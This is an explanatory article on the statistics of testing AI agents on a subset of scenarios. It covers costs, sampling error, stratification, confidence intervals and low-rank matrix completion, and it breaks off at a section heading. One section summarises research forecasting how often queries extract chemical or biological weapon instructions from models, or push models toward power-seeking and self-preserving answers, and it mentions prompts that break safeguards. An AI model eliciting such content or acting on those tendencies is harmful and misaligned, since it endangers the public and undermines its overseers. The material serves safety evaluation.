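# Testing AI policies on a subset of scenarios: sampling, low-rank prediction and their limits

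## Policies, scenarios and the cost of testing every pair

Testing on a subset of scenarios means running AI systems in only some of the situations an evaluator cares about and using the results to infer how they would behave in the rest. Pollsters similarly infer a population's views from a thousand households. AI evaluators do this mainly because testing is expensive. Many current systems work on a single task for minutes or hours, each attempt costs money, and some tests also need a human participant.

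A policy is the system under test, which can be a model, an agent or a trained controller, with its settings fixed. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. An agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and retries. Changing the scaffold makes it a different policy, even if the model stays the same. So does raising its allowance of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write and that providers bill for. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, success rates on software tasks rose by about 25 percent when the institute raised the limit from one million tokens to ten million.

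A scenario is one situation in which an evaluator tests a policy. It can be a question, a programming task, a simulated environment or a set of partners to work with. A benchmark is a published collection of scenarios with a rule for scoring them.

Put the policies in rows and the scenarios in columns, and the result is a score matrix. Each cell holds the score of one policy on one scenario. Here is an invented matrix for three airline customer-service agents:

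| | Change a date | Refund a fare | Rebook after a cancellation | Refuse a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Policy B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Policy C | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Each agent tried each scenario five times, and the cell gives the share of trials that succeeded. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) sets up its matrix the same way. The entry X_ij is 0 or 1 if agent i tried task j once, and a fraction if it tried several times. The trials are repeated because a language model usually picks its words partly at random, so a second attempt can end differently from the first. With one trial per cell, an evaluator cannot tell a policy that always succeeds from one that succeeded by chance.

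### What a full grid costs

Even the toy matrix took 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 trials. A more realistic project might compare 40 policies on 500 scenarios with five repeats of each pair, which makes 100,000 trials.

Ndzomga compiled the costs published by the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public comparison of AI agents that researchers at Princeton run with common software. The median run on SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair real bugs in software projects, cost $3.26 per task. At that price, the 100,000 trials would cost $326,000. If each trial instead takes half an hour of a person's time, the trials would take 50,000 hours, or 25 years of full-time work for one person, not counting the recruiting and briefing that human studies require.

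The mean cost per cell, which determines the total, is close to the median of $3.26, so a few very expensive runs are not inflating the total much. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, rebuilt the costs from token logs for 34 runs on 48 of the tasks. The whole grid cost $5,399.89, or about $3.31 a cell.

HAL's own evaluation cost less because it included few runs and scaffolds. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 rollouts (a rollout is one complete attempt by an agent at a task) across nine models and nine benchmarks, for about $40,000. As Ndzomga points out, this covered only one run per configuration and at most two scaffolds per benchmark. Running everything five times would have cost roughly $200,000.

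Costs vary widely around these averages. On SWE-bench Verified, the cost per task ranged from $0.08 with DeepSeek R1 to $32.00 with Claude Opus 4.1 at its high reasoning setting. One pass through the cheapest of the nine benchmarks cost $13 on average, while one pass through Online Mind2Web, a set of web-browsing tasks, cost over $450. Kapoor and colleagues did not run Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they expected it to cost about $20,000. This left a gap in their grid where the policy was most expensive, so the result is not missing at random.

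Those figures describe the models of 2025. The most expensive recent grid with a full published account is in *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine models on writing proofs of advanced mathematical results in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. Each model attempted 341 tasks, and the 3,069 runs cost $125,606, or about $41 each. At that price the imaginary project of 100,000 trials would cost $4.1 million. Runs that did not produce a valid proof took 62% of the money, since an agent that is stuck can keep spending until it reaches its $200 limit. The 59 tasks that no model solved cost nearly $30,000.

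Arnal and colleagues could run each cell only once. To check how much outcomes vary between runs, they ran two of the models three times each on a panel of 72 problems. For each model, 69 of the 72 problems had the same outcome every time. This suggests that single runs are fairly reliable for Lean proofs, where an agent can check its own work and try again until the proof compiles, but it is weak evidence about customer service, where an agent may not be able to recover from a mistake in a conversation.

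Other grids from 2026 are also expensive. In *Video2World* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build interactive simulations from video, testing nine methods on 222 instances cost about $9,700 and took 1,044 hours of agent time, or roughly half an hour per cell. Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) report in *CUA-Speedrun* that running one model, GPT-5.4, through one benchmark of long computer-use tasks cost about $4,000. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues write in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that several agents cost tens of thousands of dollars each to evaluate on ExploitBench.

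Token prices do fall, and some good policies are cheap. On the shortened version of the OSWorld benchmark that Aggarwal and colleagues used, Gemini 3.8 Flash at its low reasoning setting matched GPT-6 Astra's top score of 91.6% in almost the same time, at $0.11 per task instead of $0.71. But token use rises steeply with task length. The AI Security Institute's study, as reported by The Decoder, found that agents use thousands of tokens on a task that would take a human expert a minute, millions on one that would take an hour, and billions on one that would take a week. An evaluator who moves from hour-long tasks to week-long ones should therefore expect the cost of a cell to rise about a thousandfold, unless tokens get cheaper at the same pace.

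All these dollar amounts are rough. Srinivasan and Menzies compared HAL's published costs with their own reconstruction and found a median ratio of 1.00, but the published figure for one run was 11.7 times too high, apparently because the logs counted some tokens twice. For 16 runs of o3, the two figures differed by a factor of five because OpenAI had since cut its prices.

The number of rows grows as well. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts one pass of one agent through SWE-bench Verified at several hundred dollars, and a development cycle may involve dozens of passes, because each changed prompt or retrained model is a new policy whose row starts out empty. Unsurprisingly, public score matrices are mostly blank. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected published scores and dropped the sparsest rows and columns. This left a matrix of 84 models and 133 benchmarks,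 with a whole benchmark as each column, and scores for 23.3% of the cells. In the raw collection, the share was 7.6%.

### Why the list of scenarios has no end

Suppose the money were there and somebody filled every cell. The columns would still be a selection.

In deployment, the airline agents meet different customers, use different booking tools, hand work to different partner systems, and run into events such as a cancellation or a failed payment in varying orders. If there are 20 kinds of customer, 10 sets of tools, 10 partners and 5 events, which can occur in 120 orders, there are 20 × 10 × 10 × 120 = 240,000 scenarios. One trial of one policy on each would cost about $780,000 at the HAL price. A sixth event raises the count to 1.44 million, and if the partners are themselves policies under test, the number of possible line-ups grows even faster. These counts also omit some scenarios,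 because no list of kinds of customer is complete.

Even a full score matrix covers only a sample of the tasks that models would face in deployment, and benchmark builders usually choose that sample for convenience or interest rather than at random. Arnal and colleagues picked theorems that Lean's main library did not already cover but that were close enough to it for an agent to make progress, and they say that the result does not represent advanced mathematics as a whole. Their matrix has a score for each of nine models on all 341 tasks, but more runs on those tasks would not establish how the models would do on a new problem from a mathematician's own work.

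Chen and colleagues argue more broadly that a result at one level may not carry over to another. They cite a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, in which software developers unexpectedly took longer on their tasks when they used AI tools. Tests on coding scenarios without developers could not have revealed this, however many scenarios they included.

### What the evaluator wants from the grid

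The number of cells that can safely stay empty depends on the target quantity, which is what the evaluator wants to learn from the matrix. Three target quantities are common, and they require quite different amounts of testing.

The simplest summary of a policy's scores is their average. With m scenarios, policy i has the average score y_i = (X_i1 + X_i2 + … + X_im) / m. In the airline example, policy A averages 0.70, policy B 0.50 and policy C 0.40. The formula gives every scenario the same weight, which is right only if each scenario comes up equally often with customers. If false claims are rare, A's average across real customer requests is higher than 0.70.

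A subset of scenarios can rank the policies correctly even when its averages are far off. If the evaluator had tested only the two left-hand columns, the averages would have been 0.90, 0.70 and 0.50. All three are too high because the missing scenarios are harder, but the order is still correct. Ndzomga treats score prediction and rank prediction as separate targets for this reason, and finds that rank predictions remain much more accurate than score predictions on real agent benchmarks.

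However, even the complete grid may not settle the rankings. Suppose two policies are equally likely to succeed, and their results differ on d of the shared tasks. Each difference is then equally likely to favour either policy, so the probability that all d favour the same one is 2 × (1/2)^d. This falls below the usual 5% significance threshold only when d reaches six. On 48 tasks, therefore, a gap of less than 6/48, or 12.5 percentage points, cannot be significant even if every difference favours the same policy. Srinivasan and Menzies applied this significance test, with a correction for the large number of comparisons, to their full grid of 34 runs on 48 tasks and could not separate 225 of the 561 pairs, so a subset that reproduces such a leaderboard exactly also reproduces some noise.

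The frequency of bad outcomes is the hardest target to estimate. Policy A failed three of its five trials on the false claim. Suppose that in one of these it paid a refund to a stranger's card, while policy B failed by handing the customer to a human colleague. The matrix records both as failures. Kapoor and colleagues describe the same problem in real benchmarks for web agents, where an agent that declines to answer and one that leaks a user's credit card details both score zero. When they read the logs, they found agents booking flights with the wrong card. To count such events, an evaluator has to score them separately and run enough trials to observe them. An event that happens once in a thousand trials will probably be absent from a run of 500, and a subset of easy scenarios may leave out the situations that produce it.

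### Grounds for leaving a cell untested

An evaluator who reports on untested policy-scenario pairs needs a reason to think the missing scores would not change the conclusion. The sections below examine three such reasons.

One basis for inferring an untested cell's result is that the evaluator left the cell out at random. The tested scenarios then differ from the untested ones only by chance, and probability theory limits how large that difference is likely to be. This requires no assumptions about the policies, but the selection must actually be random. The blank for Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web was not left at random, and neither were most blanks in public data. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that popular models on popular benchmarks are over-represented in their matrix.

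Another is that a pattern fitted to the tested cells predicts the missing one. The Lean results give some reason to expect a pattern. All nine models solved 129 of the tasks, none solved 59, and in 30 of the 36 pairs of models the stronger one solved at least 95% of what the weaker one had solved. So once a weak model has proved a theorem, testing a strong one on it looks wasteful. But GPT-6 Astra, the strongest of the nine, solved 66 of the 125 tasks that no other model solved. The other eight rows contain only failures on those 125 tasks, so they offer very little evidence about which 66 Astra would solve.

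The last reason to trust a prediction is the method's track record. The evaluator hides some known scores, has the method predict them, and measures the error. Zeng and Papailiopoulos did this with their matrix, and half of their predictions fell within 4.6 points of the hidden score. This test can expose a bad pattern behind fitted predictions, and it doesn't require anyone to believe in the pattern beforehand. But an evaluator can hide only scores that someone has already measured, so the track record covers only models and benchmarks that people chose to run. It is evidence about others only to the extent that they are similar.

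## What a random sample of scenarios can prove

Suppose the airline has listed its 240,000 scenarios and can afford to run a policy on 200 of them, which costs $652 at the HAL price, compared with about $780,000 for the whole list. If a random number generator picks the 200, we can use probability theory to calculate how far the sample's pass rate is likely to be from the pass rate on the whole list.

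Score each trial 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and let p be the share of the list that the policy would pass. A randomly drawn trial misses p by 1 − p when the policy passes, which has probability p, and by p when it fails, which has probability 1 − p. Its variance, the average squared miss, is therefore p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p). The variances of independent draws add up, and dividing a sum by n divides its variance by n², so the average of n trials has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The square root of this is the standard error, the typical size of the miss:

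SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

If a policy passes 60% of the list, the pass rate measured from 200 random trials has a standard error of 0.035. About 95% of such samples give a pass rate within 1.96 standard errors, or 7 percentage points, of the true rate.

The length of the list does not appear in the formula. It matters only because an evaluator who never draws the same scenario twice learns slightly more from each draw, which multiplies the standard error by √((m − n)/(m − 1)) for a list of m scenarios. For the same policy and 200 trials:

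| Scenarios on the full list | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 500 | 0.027 |
| 5,000 | 0.034 |
| 240,000 | 0.035 |
| 1.44 million | 0.035 |

Once a list has more than a few thousand scenarios, making it longer has almost no effect on the error. More trials reduce the error, but halving it takes four times as many trials.

### A false score of 0.52

*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what can happen when someone ignores this error. In one task, an agent running DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to choose up to 5,000 training examples from a pool of 50,000 to improve a small language model's score on IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts that test whether a model follows instructions. The agent scored its early attempts on only 50 prompts. Its second attempt got 0.52, against 0.48 for the untrained model.

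The standard error at 50 prompts was 0.07, so a gap of 0.04 was weak evidence of improvement. The agent treated the gap as real and spent six rounds, each with at least 20 minutes of training, trying to reproduce or beat it. When it ran all 541 prompts, the standard error fell to 0.021 and the improvement disappeared. The untrained model scored 0.473, and the agent's best trained model, which used only eight examples, matched that score.

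The account comes from the agent's own notes on its run. The agent counted six wasted rounds in one place and about eight in another, and it also reported a bug that returned old scores, so noise was not the only cause. The formula gives the same two standard errors, with √(0.5 × 0.5/50) = 0.071 and √(0.473 × 0.527/541) = 0.021.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a benchmark as random draws from an unseen "super-population" of similar questions. On that view, the second figure, 0.021, is the likely distance between the score on these 541 prompts and the score on the whole super-population. The 541 prompts are the full benchmark, so an evaluator who cares only about them can apply the correction for list length, which brings the sampling error to zero.

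### More repeats, or more scenarios

The project in the previous section ran every policy five times on each scenario. Those repeats reduce only one part of the error. Miller splits the variance of the average score into the spread between scenarios, since some are harder than others, and the randomness within a scenario from one attempt to the next. With n scenarios and K repeats of each:

variance = (between-scenario variance + within-scenario variance/K)/n

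In Miller's example, the policy's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across scenarios, so the variance between scenarios is 1/12 and the average variance within a scenario is 1/6. An evaluator with 1,000 trials could run 200 scenarios five times each, for a standard error of 0.024, or 1,000 scenarios once each, for a standard error of 0.016. Running new scenarios is therefore better than repeating old ones whenever it takes no more resources.

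Repeats are worth running when no more scenarios are available. In another of Miller's examples, two models answer the same 198 questions. If each model answers every question ten times instead of once, the smallest gap that the test would detect 80% of the time falls from 13.2 points to 7.5.

Miller advises against reducing the randomness by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its choice of words is. Changing the temperature changes the policy being tested, and the error of the estimate may not shrink. A question that the model answered correctly 60% of the time may become one it always gets right, while one it answered correctly 40% of the time may become one it always gets wrong. In Miller's calculation, this triples the variance between questions.

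### Sampling by type, and scenarios that count as less than one

An evaluator who knows something about the scenarios in advance can get a more precise estimate than a simple random sample gives. Say half of the airline's scenarios are routine requests, which a policy passes 90% of the time, and half are disruptions, which it passes 30% of the time. A simple random sample of 200 will by chance contain more of one type than the other, which adds to the error. In stratified sampling, the evaluator divides the list into types (strata), draws a set number at random from each, and weights each type's pass rate by its share of the list. If W_h is the share of type h, p_h its pass rate and n_h the number of trials it gets, the variance of the estimate is the sum of W_h² p_h(1 − p_h)/n_h. With 100 trials of each type, the standard error is 0.027 instead of 0.035. A simple random sample would need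 320 trials to match that.

Strata also help with rare but important types of request. If false claims make up 2% of requests, a simple random sample of 200 will contain about four. The evaluator can instead run 50 false-claim scenarios and still give them a weight of 2% in the average. The weights must be accurate and come from data on real requests. Easily computed predictions of the untested scores can cut the error further through a method called control variates, which a later section covers.

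Related scenarios, by contrast, increase the variance of the estimate. Suppose the airline's testers write ten variants of each of 20 cancelled flights, for 200 scenarios in total. A policy that mishandles one variant of a cancellation will probably mishandle some of the other nine. If each group has b scenarios, and results within a group have correlation ρ, the variance is 1 + (b − 1)ρ times what the simple formula gives. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7, so the 200 scenarios give an estimate about as precise as 54 independent ones would.

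Miller measured this effect with Anthropic's models. On MGSM, a set of 250 school maths problems in ten languages each, the true standard error was 1.88 times the simple one, so the 2,500 questions were equivalent to about 700 independent ones. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, the ratio was 3.05, which makes the questions equivalent to about 1,000. But on RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10. The evaluator has to compute the ratio from the scores, because the number of groups alone does not determine it. Where there is a choice, 200 trials are better spread over one variant from each of 200 flights than over ten variants from each of 20.

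### Intervals for small samples

The usual 95% interval is the pass rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent draws follows a bell-shaped normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested how well this works on small samples in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. They simulated 80,000 evaluations of 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions, with true pass rates they had set themselves. At 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time.

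That miss is tolerable for most purposes, but the normal formula fails at the extremes. If a policy passes all 20 of its trials, the formula gives a standard error of √(1 × 0/20) = 0, and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. This implies certainty after only 20 trials, and it happens when there are no failures, which is the result safety testers hope to see. The bootstrap, which estimates the error by drawing new samples from the observed results, has the same defect, since every new sample also consists of 20 passes.

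Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of two replacements. Wilson's interval, from 1927, contains every true pass rate under which the observed result would not be surprising. After 20 passes in 20 trials, its lower end is 20/(20 + 1.96²), or 84%. The Bayesian interval is found by treating every pass rate as equally likely at first, then updating on the results, which gives a Beta(1 + passes, 1 + failures) distribution. For the same 20 passes, the lower end of this interval is also 84%.

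The main simulation somewhat favored the Bayesian method because it drew the true pass rates from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. When Bowyer and colleagues repeated the test with other distributions, the Bayesian intervals still generally did no worse than the normal ones. For small sets of related questions, the intervals were too narrow even with Miller's correction, and only a Bayesian model that included the groups reached the right coverage. Miller recommends the normal formula for evaluations with many questions, where all these methods agree, so the dispute is mostly about evaluations with fewer than a few hundred questions.

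### Two policies on the same scenarios

Most evaluators want to know whether one policy is better than another. Say policy A passes 60% of 200 scenarios and policy B passes 55%, with standard errors of 0.0346 and 0.0352. If each policy had its own random sample, the variances would add, and the standard error of the difference would be √(0.0346² + 0.0352²) = 0.049.

If both policies run on the same 200 scenarios, some of the luck cancels, because a sample with too many hard scenarios pulls both scores down. The formula then subtracts a term that depends on the correlation r between the two sets of results:

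SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

With a correlation of 0.6, this comes to 0.031. Separate samples would need 500 scenarios per policy to do as well, so testing the policies on the same scenarios saves 60% of the trials and takes no extra work.

Even so, the gap of five points is only 1.6 standard errors, below the usual significance threshold of 1.96. It corresponds to about 25 scenarios that only A passed and 15 that only B passed, with the same result for both policies on the other 160. With about 300 shared scenarios, a gap of this size would be borderline significant, and an 80% chance of detecting it takes about 610. In a similar example from Miller, where scores are less random, detecting a gap of three points takes 969 questions. When the policies play against each other, the evaluator can also choose each match based on earlier results, which a later section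 covers.

### Picking the best of many policies

Now suppose the evaluator tests 40 policies on 200 scenarios each and reports the highest score. If every policy would pass exactly 60% of the full list, their scores will still vary around 60% with a standard error of 0.035. The highest of 40 independent normal draws is on average 2.16 standard errors above the mean, so the winner will score about 67.5% by chance, even though it is no better than the others. With 50 scenarios per policy, the winner would score about 75%.

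Running every policy on the same scenarios reduces this inflation. If the results of the 40 policies on 200 shared scenarios correlate at 0.6, less of the luck differs between policies, and the expected inflation drops from 7.5 points to 4.7. The simplest fix is to run the winner again on fresh scenarios and report only the second score.

Without a second sample, the evaluator can ask for a margin that covers all the policies at once. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, puts the chance that one policy's sample average misses its true value by more than ε at no more than 2 × exp(−2nε²), for any n and any scores between 0 and 1. For k policies, the chance that at least one of them misses is at most k times as large. Setting the total to 5% and solving for ε gives

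ε = √(ln(2k/0.05)/(2n))

With 200 trials, the margin of error is 9.6 points for one policy, 13.6 for 40 and 16.3 for 1,000. The margin holds for all the policies at once, so it also holds for whichever one scores best. It grows slowly with the number of policies, but it is already wide for a single policy.

The calculation assumes that the evaluator chose all the candidates before seeing any scores. The DeepSeek agent instead designed each attempt in response to its previous benchmark score. An evaluator who develops candidates this way should hold back some scenarios until the end.

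The best result from repeated runs needs similar care. Li and colleagues list the average and the best of three runs for each model, which were 0.502 and 0.668 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The higher number suits a user who will also run the agent three times and can tell which result is best, but it is far too high as a forecast of a single run.

### Decisions fitted to the sample

Sometimes the evaluator uses the sampled scenarios to choose a setting, such as a time limit or a spending cap, and then wants to know how often it will fail on new scenarios. For a large class of such decisions, a part of optimisation theory called the scenario approach gives a guarantee without a second sample, even though reusing the data looks like the same mistake as reporting the winner's score.

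To set the time limit, the evaluator runs an agent on 300 random scenarios and uses the longest time it needed. Let t be the time that exactly 1% of all scenarios exceed. The limit is below t only if all 300 runs took less than t, which has probability 0.99^300, or 4.9%. So with 95% confidence, no more than 1% of new scenarios will run out of time, whatever the distribution of times.

*Scenario theory for multi-criteria data-driven decision making* (Garatti, Manieri and colleagues, 2026) gives the general version. The risk of a decision is the probability that a newly drawn scenario doesn't suit it. The theory bounds this risk when the decision rule meets three conditions: the order of the scenarios doesn't affect the decision, adding scenarios that the decision already suits doesn't change it, and adding one that it doesn't suit does change it. The time limit meets these conditions, since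 a shorter run doesn't change it and a longer run raises it. The bound also depends on the decision's complexity, which is roughly the number of sampled scenarios needed to determine it. The time limit needs only one, the longest run. A decision with many adjustable parts usually depends on more scenarios, so its guarantee is weaker.

Garatti and colleagues contribute a new result on decisions that must satisfy several criteria, such as a time limit and a spending cap. Treating the risks jointly gives tighter bounds than bounding each risk separately and adding them up, which is too pessimistic because the worst cases cannot all occur together.

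However, the guarantee does not cover a policy chosen for having the highest pass rate. A policy that is ten passes ahead of its rivals stays in first place after one more failure, so this selection rule violates the third condition. The theory also assumes independent draws from the distribution in which the decision will operate. The evaluator must be able to sample from that distribution but doesn't need to know it.

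### When nothing has gone wrong yet

The time-limit calculation also limits how high the failure rate could be when a test finds no failures. If each independent trial fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n trials without a failure, an evaluator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 3/n.

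Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a disastrous complication with a new technique, and gave it for samples of more than 30. Eypasch and colleagues credit it to the statistician Hanley, who published it in 1983 under the title *If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?*

For the airline, 500 clean trials are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.6%, or six wrong refunds in every thousand conversations. Ruling out a rate above one in a thousand takes 3,000 clean trials, which cost about $9,800 at the HAL price. Ruling out a rate above one in a million costs $9.8 million for each policy. If one of n trials fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n.

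Driverless cars are a well-known example of this problem. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) puts the US death rate at about one per 100 million miles of driving. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car does at least as well, a developer would need 275 million miles of driving without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars running day and night more than 12 years. The 3/n rule gives a similar distance, 300 million miles, for a rate of exactly one death per 100 million miles.

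*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), the RAND study behind these figures, found that demonstrating reliability could take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions. It concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries. Paddock told Automotive Fleet that no developer at the time had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles. Even if nobody had died in those miles, the rule would only have put an upper bound on the death rate of around 230 times that of human drivers.

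### Forecasting failures beyond the sample

A count of failures can miss large differences in how likely each request is to cause one. A chatbot might comply with one dangerous request once in 10,000 attempts and with another once in a hundred, but a single trial of each will most likely record two refusals. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) bases its method on each query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the query produces the bad behaviour. The method uses the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test set to predict the highest ones among many more queries.

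To make the prediction, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, which studies the largest values in random samples, suggests that in the upper tail of many distributions of such scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it.

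Suppose, for example, that the riskiest one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least e^−10, about 0.00005, and the riskiest one in 1,000 at least e^−7, about 0.0009. The exponent has shrunk from 10 to 7, a factor of 0.7. A straight line means that it shrinks by the same factor with every further tenfold increase in the number of queries. The riskiest query in 10,000 should then reach e^−4.9, or 0.7%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 3%, even though the best query in the evaluator's tests worked only about once in 1,000 attempts.

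To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all trying to extract instructions. They drew test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and forecast the results for larger sets, mostly of 10,000 to 90,000, whose true values they could compute. For comparison they fitted a log-normal model, which uses the average and spread of all the scores instead of only the top ten. The errors below are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means that the forecast was off by a factor of ten:

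| What they forecast | Error from the ten highest scores | Error from the log-normal model |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability in the larger set | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability (from 1,000 queries) | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output (from 1,000 queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

These forecasts are imprecise. The average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, but 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten, so a minority of large errors raises the average. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal model. This matters for safety because a forecast that is too low is worse than one that is too high.

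The experiments mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because this takes only a single pass through a model whose word probabilities are available. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 complete answers to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key word from the instructions. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half.

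They also tested ordinary use, without attackers, by writing 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) and measuring how often each led the model to pick a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, against 0.12 for the log-normal model. The advantage was smaller (0.14 against 0.18) when no prompt in the test set had pushed the model past one half, which is when a developer would need a forecast.

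This works only if the ten highest scores already belong to the tail that the line describes. Suppose one query in 50,000 contains a phrase that reliably breaks the model's safeguards, and the others have nothing like it. A test set of 1,000 queries will probably not include that phrase, in which case the ten highest scores won't reflect its effect. Jones and colleagues also assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution, which was true by construction in their experiments. Their larger sets were at most 1,000 times the size of the test sets, whereas a popular model handles billions of queries a day.

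For agents, the obstacle is cost. Sampling 100 answers from a chatbot is cheap, but running an agent 100 times on each of 1,000 scenarios would cost $326,000 at the HAL price, as much as the grid of 40 policies in the previous section.

### Looking where the failures are

If the evaluator has a good idea of where failures occur, it makes sense to use importance sampling, which means testing there more often and correcting for it afterwards. Each scenario x has a probability p(x) of coming up in deployment, and the evaluator draws it with a different probability q(x). Each failure then has weight p(x)/q(x), so a failure in a scenario drawn 50 times as often as it comes up in deployment counts as a fiftieth of a failure. The sum of these weights divided by the number of trials equals the deployment failure rate on average, as long as q(x) is above zero wherever a failure can happen.

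Suppose the airline's policy pays the wrong person only when a payment breaks down halfway through a rebooking. Such breakdowns occur in 1% of conversations, and the policy pays the wrong person in 1% of those, or one conversation in 10,000 overall. In 2,000 ordinary trials, the evaluator should expect 0.2 failures and will probably see none. If half of the 2,000 trials are payment breakdowns, the evaluator should expect ten. Each failure is then weighted by 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, the share of breakdowns in ordinary conversations divided by their share in the trials. With ten failures, the estimate is 10 × 0.02/2,000, which equals the true rate of one in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would need 100,000 trials, on average, to collect ten failures.

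If a second fault, unknown to the evaluator, strikes one in 10,000 of the other conversations, the true failure rate is about two in 10,000. The 1,000 trials outside payment breakdowns have a 90% chance of missing this fault, which leaves the estimate at around one in 10,000. In the other 10% of cases, the fault usually appears once, and that failure's weight of 1.98 makes the estimate more than five times the true rate. The method is still correct on average, but it usually reports about half the true rate, and the standard error computed from the sample doesn't reveal the underestimate.

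Jones and colleagues point out that an optimiser searching directly for failures can find prompts that no user would ever write, and can also miss common failures by searching in the wrong place. Finding a failure this way proves that it is possible, but estimating how often it will occur requires the probability p(x).

### Drawing from the right situations

Every method in this section assumes that the evaluator can sample from the situations the claim is about, or at least knows how often each one occurs. Evaluators of deployed systems can sometimes do this by sampling from logs of real requests. Benchmark scores rarely meet the condition. Miller himself describes his super-population as hypothetical, and nobody drew the questions at random from anything. Bowyer and colleagues note that the large popular benchmarks generally do not represent the tasks people use language models for. The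 standard error of 0.021 on IFEval therefore applies to other prompts of the kind IFEval's makers would have written, not to the requests a company's customers will send.

Part of the gap between a policy's benchmark score and its pass rate in deployment is easy to correct by reweighting the results. A policy that passes 90% of routine requests and 30% of disruptions scores 60% on a benchmark with equal numbers of each. If nine out of ten real requests are routine, its pass rate in deployment is 84%, which the evaluator can compute without running new trials.

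Reweighting cannot correct for kinds of scenario that the sample could not have contained. Logs go out of date as users find new things to ask for, and attackers change their queries once they learn which ones fail. Suppose the airline has run 3,000 trials without a failure, enough to put an upper bound of one in a thousand on the failure rate, and then finds that 2% of live requests are of a kind that was never on its list. The policy might fail on every one of them, so the airline can now claim only that the failure rate is below 2.1%. Another million trials from the old list without a failure would lower that bound only to 2.0%.

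## When a few scores determine the rest

A random sample of scenarios lets an evaluator estimate a policy's average score, but not its score on a particular scenario that nobody ran. Predicting that score requires an assumption about how scores relate to one another. The usual assumption is that the matrix of policies' scores on scenarios has low rank, which means that a few numbers for each policy and each scenario determine all the scores. Statisticians call this matrix completion. Candès and Recht (2008), in *Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization*, give the example of Netflix, which wanted to predict how its customers would rate films they had not yet rated.

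In the simplest case, each airline agent has a single strength, each scenario has a single weight, and the score is one multiplied by the other:

| | Change a date (weight 1.0) | Refund a fare (0.8) | Rebook after a cancellation (0.6) | Refuse a false claim (0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A (strength 1.0) | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Policy B (strength 0.8) | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
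| Policy C (strength 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Suppose the evaluator knows neither the strengths nor the weights, and has run only the top row and the left-hand column, which is six cells. B scored 0.8 times as much as A on changing a date, so it must score 0.8 times as much as A on everything else. C must score half as much. In general, the score of policy i on scenario j is

X_ij = X_i1 × X_1j / X_11

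and this fills in the other six cells exactly. The matrix has rank one because every row is a multiple of a single row. In a matrix of rank r, every row is a combination of r underlying rows, so each score is a sum of r such products.

Now suppose B pays out on every false claim, so its true score in the last column is 0 instead of 0.32. The six measured cells are the same as before, so the formula still gives 0.32. B's predicted average is 0.56, but its true average is 0.48. The ranking by average doesn't change, since C averages only 0.35. But an evaluator who trusted the prediction would pick B over C to handle false claims, even though C refuses one in five of them and B refuses none.

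### How few cells could be enough

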